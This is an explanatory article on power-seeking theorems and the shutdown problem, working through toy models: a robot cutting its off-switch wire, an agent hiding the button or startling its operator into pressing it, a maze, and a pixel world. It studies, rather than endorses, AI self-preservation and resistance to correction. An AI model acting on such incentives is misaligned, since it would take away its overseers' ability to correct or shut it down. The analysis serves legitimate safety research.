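# How far power-seeking theorems extend beyond state-based reward functions

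## What the theorems claim and what corrigibility asks

Power-seeking theorems, developed mainly in AI safety research, describe what agents with very different goals have reason to do in common. Their usual conclusion is that under most goals an agent does at least as well by keeping its options open as by closing them. Shutdown closes nearly all options, so most goals give the agent a reason to avoid it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the result that most later ones build on, for agents that act optimally and whose goals concern only which states of the world come about. Does the conclusion still hold for an agent whose goal concerns how it acts rather than which states result?

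How far the theorems extend matters for *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, without trying to prevent or cause either. If the theorems apply to every kind of goal, a corrigible agent is an unlikely exception that its designers must deliberately engineer. The designers may have an easier option if the theorems apply only to goals about states, because they could give the agent another kind of goal.

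### A robot with an off switch

Suppose a robot sweeps a warehouse and has an off button. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and this example needs only three: on with a working button, on with the button's wire cut, and off. Each minute the robot takes one *action*: it sweeps, cuts the wire or switches itself off. The operator has a one-in-ten chance of pressing the button in any minute that the robot sweeps with the button working. Once off, the robot stays off. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the robot reached its current state.

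A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action in every situation, such as "sweep whatever happens" or "cut the wire, then sweep". The goal is expressed as a *reward*, a number for each moment. A *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward t minutes away is multiplied by γ^t. Because chance affects what happens, a policy has an expected total, which is each possible discounted total times its probability, added up. Some goals assign a number to a whole outcome instead of to each moment, and the same kind of average is then called the *expected utility*. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average.

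Suppose the reward is 1 for every minute the robot is on and 0 for every minute it is off, with γ = 0.9. If the robot always sweeps, it is still on a minute later with probability 0.9, so its expected total is V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, or about 5.3. If it cuts the wire at once, it stays on for good and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Cutting the wire is therefore optimal, even though the reward doesn't refer to the button. If the reward is instead 1 for every minute off and 0 for every minute on, the best policy is for the robot to switch itself off immediately, for a total of 9. Sweeping until the operator presses the button would yield about 4.7. Under both rewards, the optimal policy takes the shutdown decision away from the operator.

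### Four things a goal can range over

Both of those rewards are *state-based*, meaning they depend only on which state the world is in, not on the action taken or the path that led there. A state in which the wire is cut gets the same reward whether the robot cut it or a mouse chewed through it.

A goal can also be defined over *observation histories*. If the robot's camera takes a picture every minute, its observation history is the whole sequence of pictures, without the robot's actions. One such goal gives one point if the pictures show a dirty floor and later a clean one. This goal depends on the order of events, which a state-based reward cannot capture unless the state stores a record of the past. The robot still gets the same reward no matter who cleans the floor, as long as the pictures are the same.

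*Action-observation histories* include the robot's actions as well as its camera's pictures, so two different courses of action always count as different outcomes, even when the pictures are identical. A goal defined over these histories could give the robot a point for every picture of a clean floor, but a total of zero if it ever cut the wire.

Finally, a goal can range over whole policies. The robot might score one point if its policy prescribes stopping whenever someone presses the button, so the score depends on what the robot would do. In a month when nobody touches the button, an obedient robot and a defiant one can leave the same history of actions and pictures and differ only in their policies.

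Each wider domain includes the narrower ones, at least when the observations reveal the state. For example, a score for observation histories is also a score for action-observation histories that ignores the actions. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal along these lines. In the standard one, the reward depends on a state, an action and the next state, so it can already score single actions. The state-based rewards of Turner and colleagues are a narrower case. Among the widest are arbitrary functions of trajectories, which the paper defines to include the agent's actions, and arbitrary functions of policies. Some goals used in practice need that breadth. Regularised reinforcement learning, for instance, adds a term to the reward that depends on the policy's action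 probabilities. But Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general, so a domain that can express a corrigible goal does not necessarily provide a way to train a corrigible agent.

### Instrumental convergence in words and in theorems

The idea behind the theorems predates them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named it *instrumental convergence* and gave it its usual wording, which says that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Correction threatens two of these values, self-preservation and what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by continuing to exist. It is also more likely to achieve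 its present goal if it still has that goal later, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to the goal. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity matters even more than survival for software, which can copy itself and move between machines.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the instrumental convergence thesis's inference from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one. A further step leads to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would seek these things to a degree that would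 permanently disempower humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the thesis implies a catastrophic difficulty in switching agents off only with substantial extra assumptions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is a little more favourable. The paper finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but perhaps limited predictive use.

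A theorem must specify which goals are in the "wide range", how the agent chooses and what the environment must look like. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made an early attempt in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their universe consists of separate regions, and a pool of resources determines which actions the agent can take in each. The agent's utility is a sum of one term per region and depends only on the final state. Suppose that nothing that happens in one region affects the agent's utility, and that the agent can extract resources there without permanently using up others. If those resources would make possible a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could achieve without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The result also holds if the agent cares mildly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's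 state could affect its utility.

They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of m cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields a unit of energy and leaves an X, while flipping a cell between 0 and 1 uses a unit. The agent's goal is to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has weight zero and at least m cells elsewhere start at 0, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of that region's cells.

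The theorem assumes that the agent's goal depends on resources. Goals that extra resources cannot advance do not meet its premises, nor do goals that score what the agent does to a region rather than how the region ends up. Shutdown fits the model awkwardly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that the agent's death could be represented by a state after which its actions have no effect, but they call such devices ad hoc.

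Turner and colleagues dropped the assumption about resources and counted goals instead. Suppose the robot can switch itself off now, or carry on and finish for good in either the north hall or the south hall, and its score depends only on where it finishes. There are six ways to assign the values 5, 2 and 0 to the three final states. "Off" receives the 5 in two of them, so carrying on is the better choice in the other four. Any three different numbers give the same four-to-two split. The six variants form the *orbit* of the goal, and "most" in these theorems means that in every orbit at least as many members favour the one option as favour the other. The count gives each variant equal weight and contains no information about which variant training would produce, so it comes closer to Goal Realization than to Goal Pursuit. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the counting beyond optimal agents,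 to decision rules whose choices can be redirected by reshuffling values in this way.

### What corrigibility asks

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, brought the problem of correction into formal shape. A corrigible agent in their sense at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or modifies itself. To have something small enough to calculate with, they reduced this to an agent with a shutdown button and listed five desiderata for its utility function:

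1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives no incentive to press the button or otherwise cause the press.
4. It gives an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues its ordinary task.

The ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed is easy to overlook. It matters because an agent that prefers to be off, but cannot reach the button itself, may alarm its programmers into pressing it.

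In their model, the agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. The utility function is U(a₁, o, a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the actions and o is the observation, so it is defined over action-observation histories. The obvious choice of U scores the ordinary task if nobody presses the button and assigns a fixed utility c to shutting down if somebody does. The agent's behaviour then depends on c. Suppose its ordinary behaviour scores 10 on the task, with a 0.5 chance of a press. It can also hide the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, or startle the operator into pressing it, which raises the chance to 0.9. Either action lowers the task score by 1.

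| Payoff c for shutting down | Behave normally | Hide the button | Startle the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot hides the button if the payoff c is low and provokes someone to press it if c is high. It behaves normally only when c is between 7.75 and 10.25, and that range narrows towards 10, the value of the task, as the tricks reduce the robot's utility less. Soares and colleagues prove the general form of both failures.

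Utility indifference, a refinement that goes back to Soares's co-author Stuart Armstrong, keeps the balance automatically by adding a correction term that makes the expected utility after a press equal to the expected utility without one, whatever the agent did first. The agent then obeys the button and will not give up utility to change the odds of a press in the way the table shows. But it also will not give up any utility, however little, to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. And it acts as though a press could never happen, which produces odd plans. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails has an expected utility of 10, because the agent then counts only heads, the one case without a press. So the agent builds the arm, even though it is not supposed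 to cause a press. Soares and colleagues concluded that no corrigible solution to the shutdown problem yet existed.

### Most goals and some goal

This literature covers two separate questions: whether *most* goals of a given kind lead an agent to resist correction, and whether *some* useful goal of that kind leads it to accept correction. Soares and colleagues addressed both in one paper. They claimed that almost any utility function gives an agent an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, and that nobody had yet found one that meets all five desiderata.

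A count over orbits can settle whether most goals create an incentive to resist shutdown, but not whether some useful goal avoids it. If only two of the six goals in an orbit lack that incentive, one of those two might still be useful. A single useful example would settle the second question. A utility function that scores every outcome the same does not qualify, because it gives the agent no reason to do any task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a candidate. Its top-priority term gives +1 when the agent waits for the human's decision and −1 when it goes ahead without waiting or shuts itself off, and the ordinary task ranks last. Some alignment researchers hold that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning at odds with the way capable agents pursue goals, and a favourable count would not by itself answer their objection.

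Choosing from a class of goals with no general tendency to resist shutdown does not guarantee a corrigible goal. The utility function behind the table is not state-based, because it scores the robot's own act of shutting down, but the robot still hides the button if c is badly chosen. The earlier sample goal, which gives points for clean floors but none after the robot cuts the wire, has a similar gap, because the robot can push a shelf in front of the button and keep its score. Soares and colleagues expected penalties in general to have this problem, since an agent that still has a reason to resist will search for a way of resisting that the penalty does not cover.

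## A maze with a shutdown state: optimal policies under rewards on states

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a small maze of eight states: a start, three states in a left room, three in a right room, and shutdown. Every action in the maze has only one possible result, though the theorems also allow for chance. The table lists the possible moves and uses simpler state names than the original.

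| From | The agent can move to |
|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0 or shutdown |
| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |
| Shutdown | Shutdown |

The rooms differ only in that the agent can stay in R2 indefinitely but has to leave L2 after one step. A state where the agent can stay is a *1-cycle*, and the maze has four: L1, R1, R2 and shutdown. Shutdown is also *terminal*, since no action leads out of it.

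Turner and colleagues keep the maze's moves fixed and ask how the best first move changes as the rewards on its eight states vary.

### What a policy amounts to when only states count

If rewards depend only on states, all that matters about a policy is how often it takes the agent to each state, and how soon. The *visit distribution* of a policy π from a state s records this:

f(π, s, γ) = E[ e(s₀) + γ·e(s₁) + γ²·e(s₂) + … ]

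Here s₀ is the starting state s, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state, and E is the average over chance events. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is in L1. If it stays there, its visit distribution has a 10 for L1 and zeros elsewhere. If it alternates between L1 and L2, the distribution has about 5.26 for L1 and 4.74 for L2. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so a policy can only divide a fixed total among the states.

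A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all states, of each state's entry in the policy's visit distribution multiplied by that state's reward. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same expected total under every state-based reward, even if their actions differ. If actions were rewarded, the totals could differ, and the argument would need a different starting point.

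The agent has eleven different visit distributions to choose from at the start, which can be thought of as its options. Six go through the right room, four go through the left room, and one is immediate shutdown. Some options are never worth choosing over all the others. Alternating between R1 and R2, for example, can't beat both staying in R1 and staying in R2. An option is *non-dominated* if some reward function and some discount rate between 0 and 1 make it strictly better than every other option. Only five of the eleven qualify:

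- shut down at once;
- go to L1 and stay;
- go to L2 and alternate between L2 and L1;
- go to R1 and stay;
- go to R2 and stay.

Alternating is worthwhile in the left room because it's the only way to keep coming back to L2.

### Optimality probability and POWER

Suppose that we don't know the agent's reward function, but have a probability distribution D over the possibilities. The *optimality probability* of an action is the chance that a reward function drawn from D has an optimal policy that takes it:

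P_D(s, a, γ) = probability, for R drawn from D, that some optimal policy for R at discount rate γ takes action a in state s

A convenient D gives each state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If γ = 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so left, right and shutdown each have a one-in-three chance of being optimal. As γ approaches 1, the best choice depends on where the agent can spend the rest of its time, and the probabilities approach 0.47 for right, 0.29 for left and 0.24 for shutdown.

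These numbers depend on D. If D puts all its weight on the reward function that gives 1 to L0 and 0 to every other state, left is optimal with probability 1 and right with probability 0. We therefore need another way to make sense of the claim that right is *usually* better, and the orbits provide one.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(R, s, γ) be the highest total an agent can expect from state s under the reward function R. Averaging V* over D would give a rough measure of power, but it has two faults. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it's already in, which it can't affect, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER corrects both:

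POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(R, s, γ) − R(s) ], averaged over R drawn from D

With independent uniform rewards, shutdown's expected reward is 1/2. An agent in shutdown stays there, so its expected discounted reward from the next step onwards is (1/2) × (γ + γ² + …) = (1/2) × γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by the factor (1 − γ)/γ gives 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate.

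An agent in R1 can settle in either R1 or R2 from the next step onwards, and it picks whichever has the higher reward. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a single draw, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3, again at every discount rate.

L1 lies in between. If L1 has the higher reward of the two left-hand states, the agent stays there and does as well as it would in the right room. If L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. The average is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.59 for γ = 0.9 and falls to 7/12 at γ = 1.

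An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER. For a patient agent, large differences in POWER come mostly from steps it can't reverse. Turner and colleagues prove (Proposition 5.5) that if two states can reach each other in one step, and rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Shutdown can change POWER by more because the agent can't return from it.

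*Empowerment*, an older information-theoretic measure, is how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes a chosen number of steps later. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because this number is arbitrary. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number is even or odd, however large it is.

But POWER also depends on D. If all of D's probability is on the reward function that assigns 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state, shutdown has the highest POWER in the maze.

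### Why at least as many rewards favour the right room

Turner and colleagues avoid having to choose D by comparing each reward function with its own permutations. For example, one permutation swaps L0 with R0, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2, and leaves the start and shutdown alone. It turns each of the four left-hand options into a right-hand option, so "go to L2, then alternate" becomes "go to R2, then alternate". In general, a set of options B *contains a copy* of a set A if some permutation that swaps states in pairs or leaves them in place turns every option in A into an option in B. The right room therefore contains a copy of the left room, but not the reverse, because the left room has only four options and the right room has six.

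To see what follows, take any reward function R under which going left is strictly better than going right. Let R′ be the reward function in which each pair of states has swapped rewards. Write V_left(R) for the most the agent can collect under R if it starts by going left, and V_right(R) for the most it can collect if it starts by going right. Then

V_right(R′) ≥ V_left(R) > V_right(R) ≥ V_left(R′).

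V_right(R′) is at least V_left(R) because the right room contains a copy of the agent's best left-hand option, and the copy yields the same reward under R′ as the original does under R. For the same reason, no left-hand option yields more under R′ than its copy does under R, so V_right(R) is at least V_left(R′). We assumed that V_left(R) is strictly greater than V_right(R), so right is strictly better than left under R′. Shutdown has the same reward under R and R′, so if it was no better than left under R, it is no better than right under R′.

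So every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right. No two reward functions share a partner, because swapping the rewards again restores the original. Therefore, at least as many members of any orbit favour right as favour left.

"At least as many" allows ties. For example, the eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven form an orbit. Left is better under three of them, right is better under three, and the rooms are equally good under the two that put the 1 on the start or on shutdown. If the single state gets −1 instead, the counts are no longer equal. Right is then strictly better when the −1 is on L0 or L1, and left is strictly better only when it's on R0. A −1 on L1 makes left worse because an agent in the left room can't avoid L1 for long, while an agent in the right room can avoid either R1 or R2.

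The theorems are about orbits of probability distributions over reward functions. A single reward function is the special case in which the distribution D puts all its probability on that function. If D draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves D unchanged, so D is the only member of its orbit. The theorems then imply that, under D, right is at least as likely to be optimal as left. If the common distribution is also continuous and bounded, like the uniform one above, right is strictly more likely to be optimal whenever 0 < γ < 1.

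### Which results hold at which discount rates

At γ = 1, the agent maximises its average reward per step over the long run, so a reward it receives only once has no effect. Suppose L0 has a reward of 100 and every other state has a reward between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 goes left, because the visit to L0 is worth 90 and everything after that is worth at most 8.1. An agent that maximises its average reward ignores the reward at L0 and goes wherever its long-run average will be highest.

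A policy's *recurrent state distribution* is the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run, such as all of it in R1, or half in L1 and half in L2. In the table below, "usually" means under most members of every orbit.

| Result | Conclusion | Main condition | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | State s usually has more POWER than s′ | The options at s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at s′ | 0 to 1 |
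| Proposition 6.9, part 1 | Action a usually seeks more POWER than a′ | The options after a contain a copy of those after a′, and the agent can't return after a′ | 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9, part 2 | Action a is usually more likely to be optimal than a′ | The same copy, and the agent can reach the states behind a and a′ only by taking one of these actions (or an equivalent one) straight away | 0 to 1 |
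| Proposition 6.12 | State s usually has more POWER than s′ | The recurrent distributions at s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones at s′ | 1 only |
| Theorem 6.13 | An optimal policy is usually more likely to settle in D than in D′, two sets of recurrent distributions | D contains a copy of D′, and the remaining non-dominated ones involve none of the same states | 1 only (average reward) |
| Corollary 6.14 | An optimal policy is usually more likely to settle somewhere other than a given 1-cycle than in it | Some policy is certain to settle in that 1-cycle, and some other policy in a different one | 1 only (average reward) |

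The results on POWER also require bounded rewards. All the comparisons are pairwise. Most members of an orbit may give shutdown less POWER than L1, and most may give L1 less POWER than R1, but the two groups need not have the same members.

Proposition 6.9 settles the choice between left and right at every discount rate, but it doesn't apply to the choice between right and shutdown, because the right-hand options contain no copy of the shutdown option. An agent that chooses shutdown spends every later step in a single state, while an agent that goes right must first pass through R0, where it can't stay. R1 still has more POWER than shutdown under most members of every orbit.

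We need Corollary 6.14 for the choice involving shutdown. It concerns only where a policy ends up, and it implies that average-optimal policies usually settle somewhere other than shutdown. The corollary applies equally to R2, or to a particular spot in the middle of a room where a robot might stand idle. A robot that settles elsewhere may still cross that spot, but shutdown is terminal, so an agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

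Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that more symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency, which answered a question Turner and colleagues had raised. If each reward function that favours the smaller set has n suitable permutations that reverse the choice, and no two of these ever produce the same variant, then at least n times as many members of every orbit favour the larger set. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a quantitative version of Corollary 6.14. In the maze, n is 3, because when shutdown is strictly the best place to settle, swapping its reward with that of L1, R1 or R2 makes staying on better. So at least three times as many variants favour staying on as shutting down, which is consistent with the probability of 0.24 for shutdown under uniform rewards.

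The last two results in the table don't cover an agent with γ = 0.99, even though it is patient. For any single reward function, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1. That threshold depends on the reward function, as the example of the 100 on L0 suggests, so no one value of γ works for them all. Turner and colleagues left the link between average reward and discount rates just below 1 to future work. They also conjectured that optimal policies at such rates tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this step.

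### More POWER without being optimal more often

Although POWER is an average of optimal values, an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, so optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives an example with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1. The agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, or north-east to a state with a POWER of 2/3, the average of the highest of two. Going north therefore seeks more POWER, but it is optimal with probability 1/3, while going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3.

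The following layout produces these numbers. North leads to a landing, where the agent can stay or walk on to a junction. North-east leads directly to the junction. From the junction, the agent can go to either of two rooms and stay there. The agent can settle in three places from the landing but only two from the junction, so the landing has more POWER. But going north is best only if the landing has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise one of the rooms has the highest reward, and going through the landing delays reaching it.

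The landing has higher POWER but a lower optimality probability, because POWER averages how much the agent can get, while optimality probability measures how often an action is best. Under the third of reward functions that favour the landing, an agent that went north-east would lose some reward on every later step. Under the other two thirds, an agent that went north would lose only a little time.

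The example also rules out a general theorem that actions which usually seek more POWER are usually optimal. By Proposition 6.12, north seeks more POWER under most members of every orbit. But the distribution with independent uniform rewards is the only member of its orbit, and north-east is more likely to be optimal under it.

The two measures do agree at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of places to settle and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set is then usually both optimal and the one that seeks more POWER. The choice between shutdown and either room of the maze is a fork. The choice between the landing and the junction in the example isn't, because both lead to the two rooms. Turner and colleagues think forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

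In many pairs of options, neither option contains a copy of the other, and the theorems don't apply to these pairs. Tarsney proves that this kind of gap also exists in a more general decision-theoretic setting, where neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal ranks all the options an agent might face. Such a goal doesn't help predict what the agent will choose among options it leaves unranked.

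### The premises

The maze satisfies every premise of the theorems. Other cases change one or more of them.

1. **The environment is finite and the agent always knows which state it is in.** Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks are only partly observable. Turner and Tadepalli drop this requirement in their analysis of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

2. **The agent follows an optimal policy.** Learned policies are rarely optimal, and the difference can reverse a comparison of power. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent with an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. POWER ranks the second state higher because it offers three outcomes instead of two. But an agent that learns by trial and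 error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can do more from the first state. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with *retargetability*, which they illustrate with Pac-Man as well as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

3. **The reward depends only on the state.** Because of this premise, a visit distribution contains everything that matters about a policy. A world in which the agent flips pixels allows a direct comparison with goals that range over observations or actions. The premise also fails for the proposals of the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, and for designs that reward an agent for deferring to people. The three-state correction problem keeps it, and tests whether corrigibility is possible within it.

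4. **The environment has suitable symmetries.** Turner and colleagues expect them to be common in structured environments, such as a building with several similar rooms. But a copy has to be exact, and irregular chance events easily spoil it. If the agent slipped one time in ten when it tried to stay in R1 or R2 and one time in five in L1, the swap would no longer turn left-hand options into right-hand ones. The verdict also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose the agent could choose among five ways of being off, each with its own terminal state. Theorem 6.13 would then favour shutdown over the right room, which has only two places to settle. The pixel-flipping world bears on this premise too, because scoring the agent's actions changes which outcomes count as different.

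5. **"Most" is a count over permutations.** Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the members of an orbit aren't equally likely in practice, although the count weights them equally. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How much the count reveals about one particular agent is the issue in the Dreamland problem.

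## A pixel-flipping world: one choice scored by states, observations and actions

The maze argument relied on rewards that depend only on states. Turner and Tadepalli restate the theorems in a form that doesn't mention states, so it also covers objectives over observation histories and action-observation histories. We can keep one world and one choice fixed, change only what the objective scores, and count the variants again.

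### The theorems without a Markov decision process

The general form starts with a list of d possible outcomes. An outcome is whatever the objective assigns a value to, such as the state the agent ends up in, a whole history, or the receipt of a physical item. An *outcome lottery* x is a list of d probabilities, one for each outcome, that add up to 1. A utility function u is a list of d values. The expected utility of x under u is

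x · u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d

The formula is *linear*, because each outcome contributes only its value times its probability.

The agent chooses from a finite set C of lotteries it can bring about. Let A be the lotteries available after one action and B those available after another. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes in pairs, each of which turns A into a different part of B and leaves the other copies unchanged. If each of these swaps also leaves C as a whole unchanged, the n-to-one result described for the maze also applies here, so B does at least as well as A in at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit.

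The visit distributions in the maze are a special case. Multiplied by 1 − γ, their entries add up to 1, so they are lotteries over states. The general form also covers agents that don't know which state the world is in, and worlds where the next state depends on the whole past. A Markov decision process is one way to generate a set of lotteries. The theorem requires that set to be finite, the utility to be linear in the probabilities, and B to contain exact copies of A.

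Copies are easy to find in a world without chance, where every lottery puts probability 1 on a single outcome. One swap of outcomes turns any lottery into any other, so we can compare two actions by counting the outcomes that each makes possible. Suppose one action makes *a* outcomes possible and the other makes *b* different outcomes possible. Across the permutations of a *strict ranking*, in which no two outcomes have the same value, each of these *a* + *b* outcomes is the best of them equally often. The second action is therefore better in *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the permutations.

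### Two pixels and four moves

Suppose an agent controls a screen with two pixels, both initially off. It makes four moves, each flipping one pixel, and sees the screen after every move. If its first move flips pixel 1, the screen freezes and the later moves have no effect. Freezing represents shutdown because it ends the agent's control over the screen.

Two digits describe the screen, with 1 for a pixel that is on. If the agent starts by flipping pixel 1, it sees 10 four times. If it starts with pixel 2, it sees 01 and then has three free moves, so it might see 01, 11, 10 and 11. The free moves allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences, which all end in 00 or 11 because four flips leave an even number of pixels on.

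| What the objective scores | Outcomes after freezing | Outcomes after staying live | Share of strict rankings that favour staying live |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The final image and one further action | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| The observation history | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The action-observation history | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

The world and the first choice are the same in every row.

The first row is the state-based case. An image alone isn't a full state, because 10 can appear on both a live screen and a frozen one. To make this world a Markov decision process, each state must also include the number of moves made so far and whether the screen is frozen. If the agent then stays in its last state forever and maximises its average reward, only the last state matters. The agent can choose from one such state on the frozen side and two on the live side.

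Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues applies to the comparison with shutdown in the pixel world at every discount rate. It didn't apply in the maze because shutdown took effect immediately there. In the pixel world, both branches pass through one new state per move before they settle, so we can swap each frozen state with the state at the same step of a live path. The proposition guarantees only that at least as many variants favour staying live as favour freezing. The stronger two-to-one ratio is for average reward.

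### From final images to whole histories

Scoring the observation history instead of the final image raises the share from 2/3 to 8/9, and the gap grows with the length of the episode. Over 50 moves, the two-pixel agent can still reach only two final images if it stays live, but it can produce 2⁴⁹ observation histories, or about 560 trillion. If it freezes the screen, it can produce only one.

The difference is larger on a bigger screen. With 100 × 100 pixels and 50 moves, an agent has 10,000 choices at each of the 49 moves after the first, so it can produce 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories if it stays live. For every utility function over those histories, at most one in about 10¹⁹⁶ of its variants strictly favours freezing.

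The same method applies when the agent loses only part of its control. Suppose the first move leaves the agent able to flip only two of the 10,000 pixels, instead of freezing the screen. The agent can then produce 2⁴⁹ histories. The other branch still contains more than 10¹⁸¹ copies of that set of histories, so the tendency to avoid the restriction is nearly as overwhelming as the tendency to avoid freezing.

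State-based rewards produce a weaker power-seeking tendency because they limit how histories can be scored. A Markov decision process adds up discounted per-step rewards, so it can't assign an arbitrary value to each history. With average reward, all histories that end in the same final state get the same score. A general utility function over observation histories can score each history separately, and an agent that keeps control of the screen can choose among nearly all of these histories.

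Moving beyond state-based rewards doesn't by itself weaken the case for power-seeking. If trajectories contain only observations, a larger share of goals favors staying on when the goals are about how events unfold than when they are about where events end.

### When actions count as part of the outcome

The tendency disappears in the last row of the table. On the live side, adding the actions to the history creates no new outcomes, because the images already show which pixel the agent flipped at each move. On the frozen side, the agent can still choose among eight sequences of moves, which all produce the same four images. An objective over action-observation histories can give each sequence a different value, so the frozen side now has eight outcomes instead of one.

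The two sides are now the same size, so each contains a copy of the other, and the swap used for the maze works in both directions. Every orbit therefore contains as many objectives that strictly favour freezing as strictly favour staying live.

The even split doesn't make a typical utility function over action-observation histories desirable. If someone assigned values to these histories at random, the best sequence of moves would look like aimless twitching, and half of the time it would begin by freezing the screen, whether or not anybody wanted that. Any behaviour, obedient or not, is optimal for some utility function of this kind.

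Rewarding single actions has a different effect from scoring whole action sequences. Suppose the agent sees its final image and takes one more action, and the reward depends on both. The live side has two possible final images and two actions, which gives four outcomes. The frozen side has one image and two actions, which gives two outcomes. The ratio is still two to one because the extra action doubles both counts.

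More generally, in a world without chance, we can treat each pair of a state and an action as a new state. A reward on the pair is then a state-based reward in the enlarged world, and the original theorems apply wherever that world has the right symmetries. Average reward depends only on what the agent does once it has settled. If the agent has the same number of actions in every final state, scoring the action multiplies the number of outcomes on each side by the same factor.

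An objective that scores only the immediate action can favour a fatal choice. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game in which the player has five actions. Suppose that four of them would kill the player and only climbing down the ladder is safe. Because there are more fatal actions than safe ones, an agent that maximises only the reward for its first action will choose a fatal one under at least four times as many variants as it chooses the ladder. If the agent cares about where it ends up, most variants favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider a tendency over immediate actions less concerning than one over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

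### What if a switched-off agent takes no actions?

The 8-against-8 count assumes that an agent keeps choosing moves after the screen freezes. That is reasonable for a robot whose computer still runs after it loses the connection to its motors, but not for one that someone has switched off.

The following calculation is not Turner's, though it uses the same counting. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 first switches the agent off, and that an agent that is off takes no actions. Then only one action-observation history begins with that flip, because no further actions follow it. There are still eight histories in which the agent stays on, so the count is again 8 against 1, and staying on is better for 8/9 of strict rankings, as it was for observation histories.

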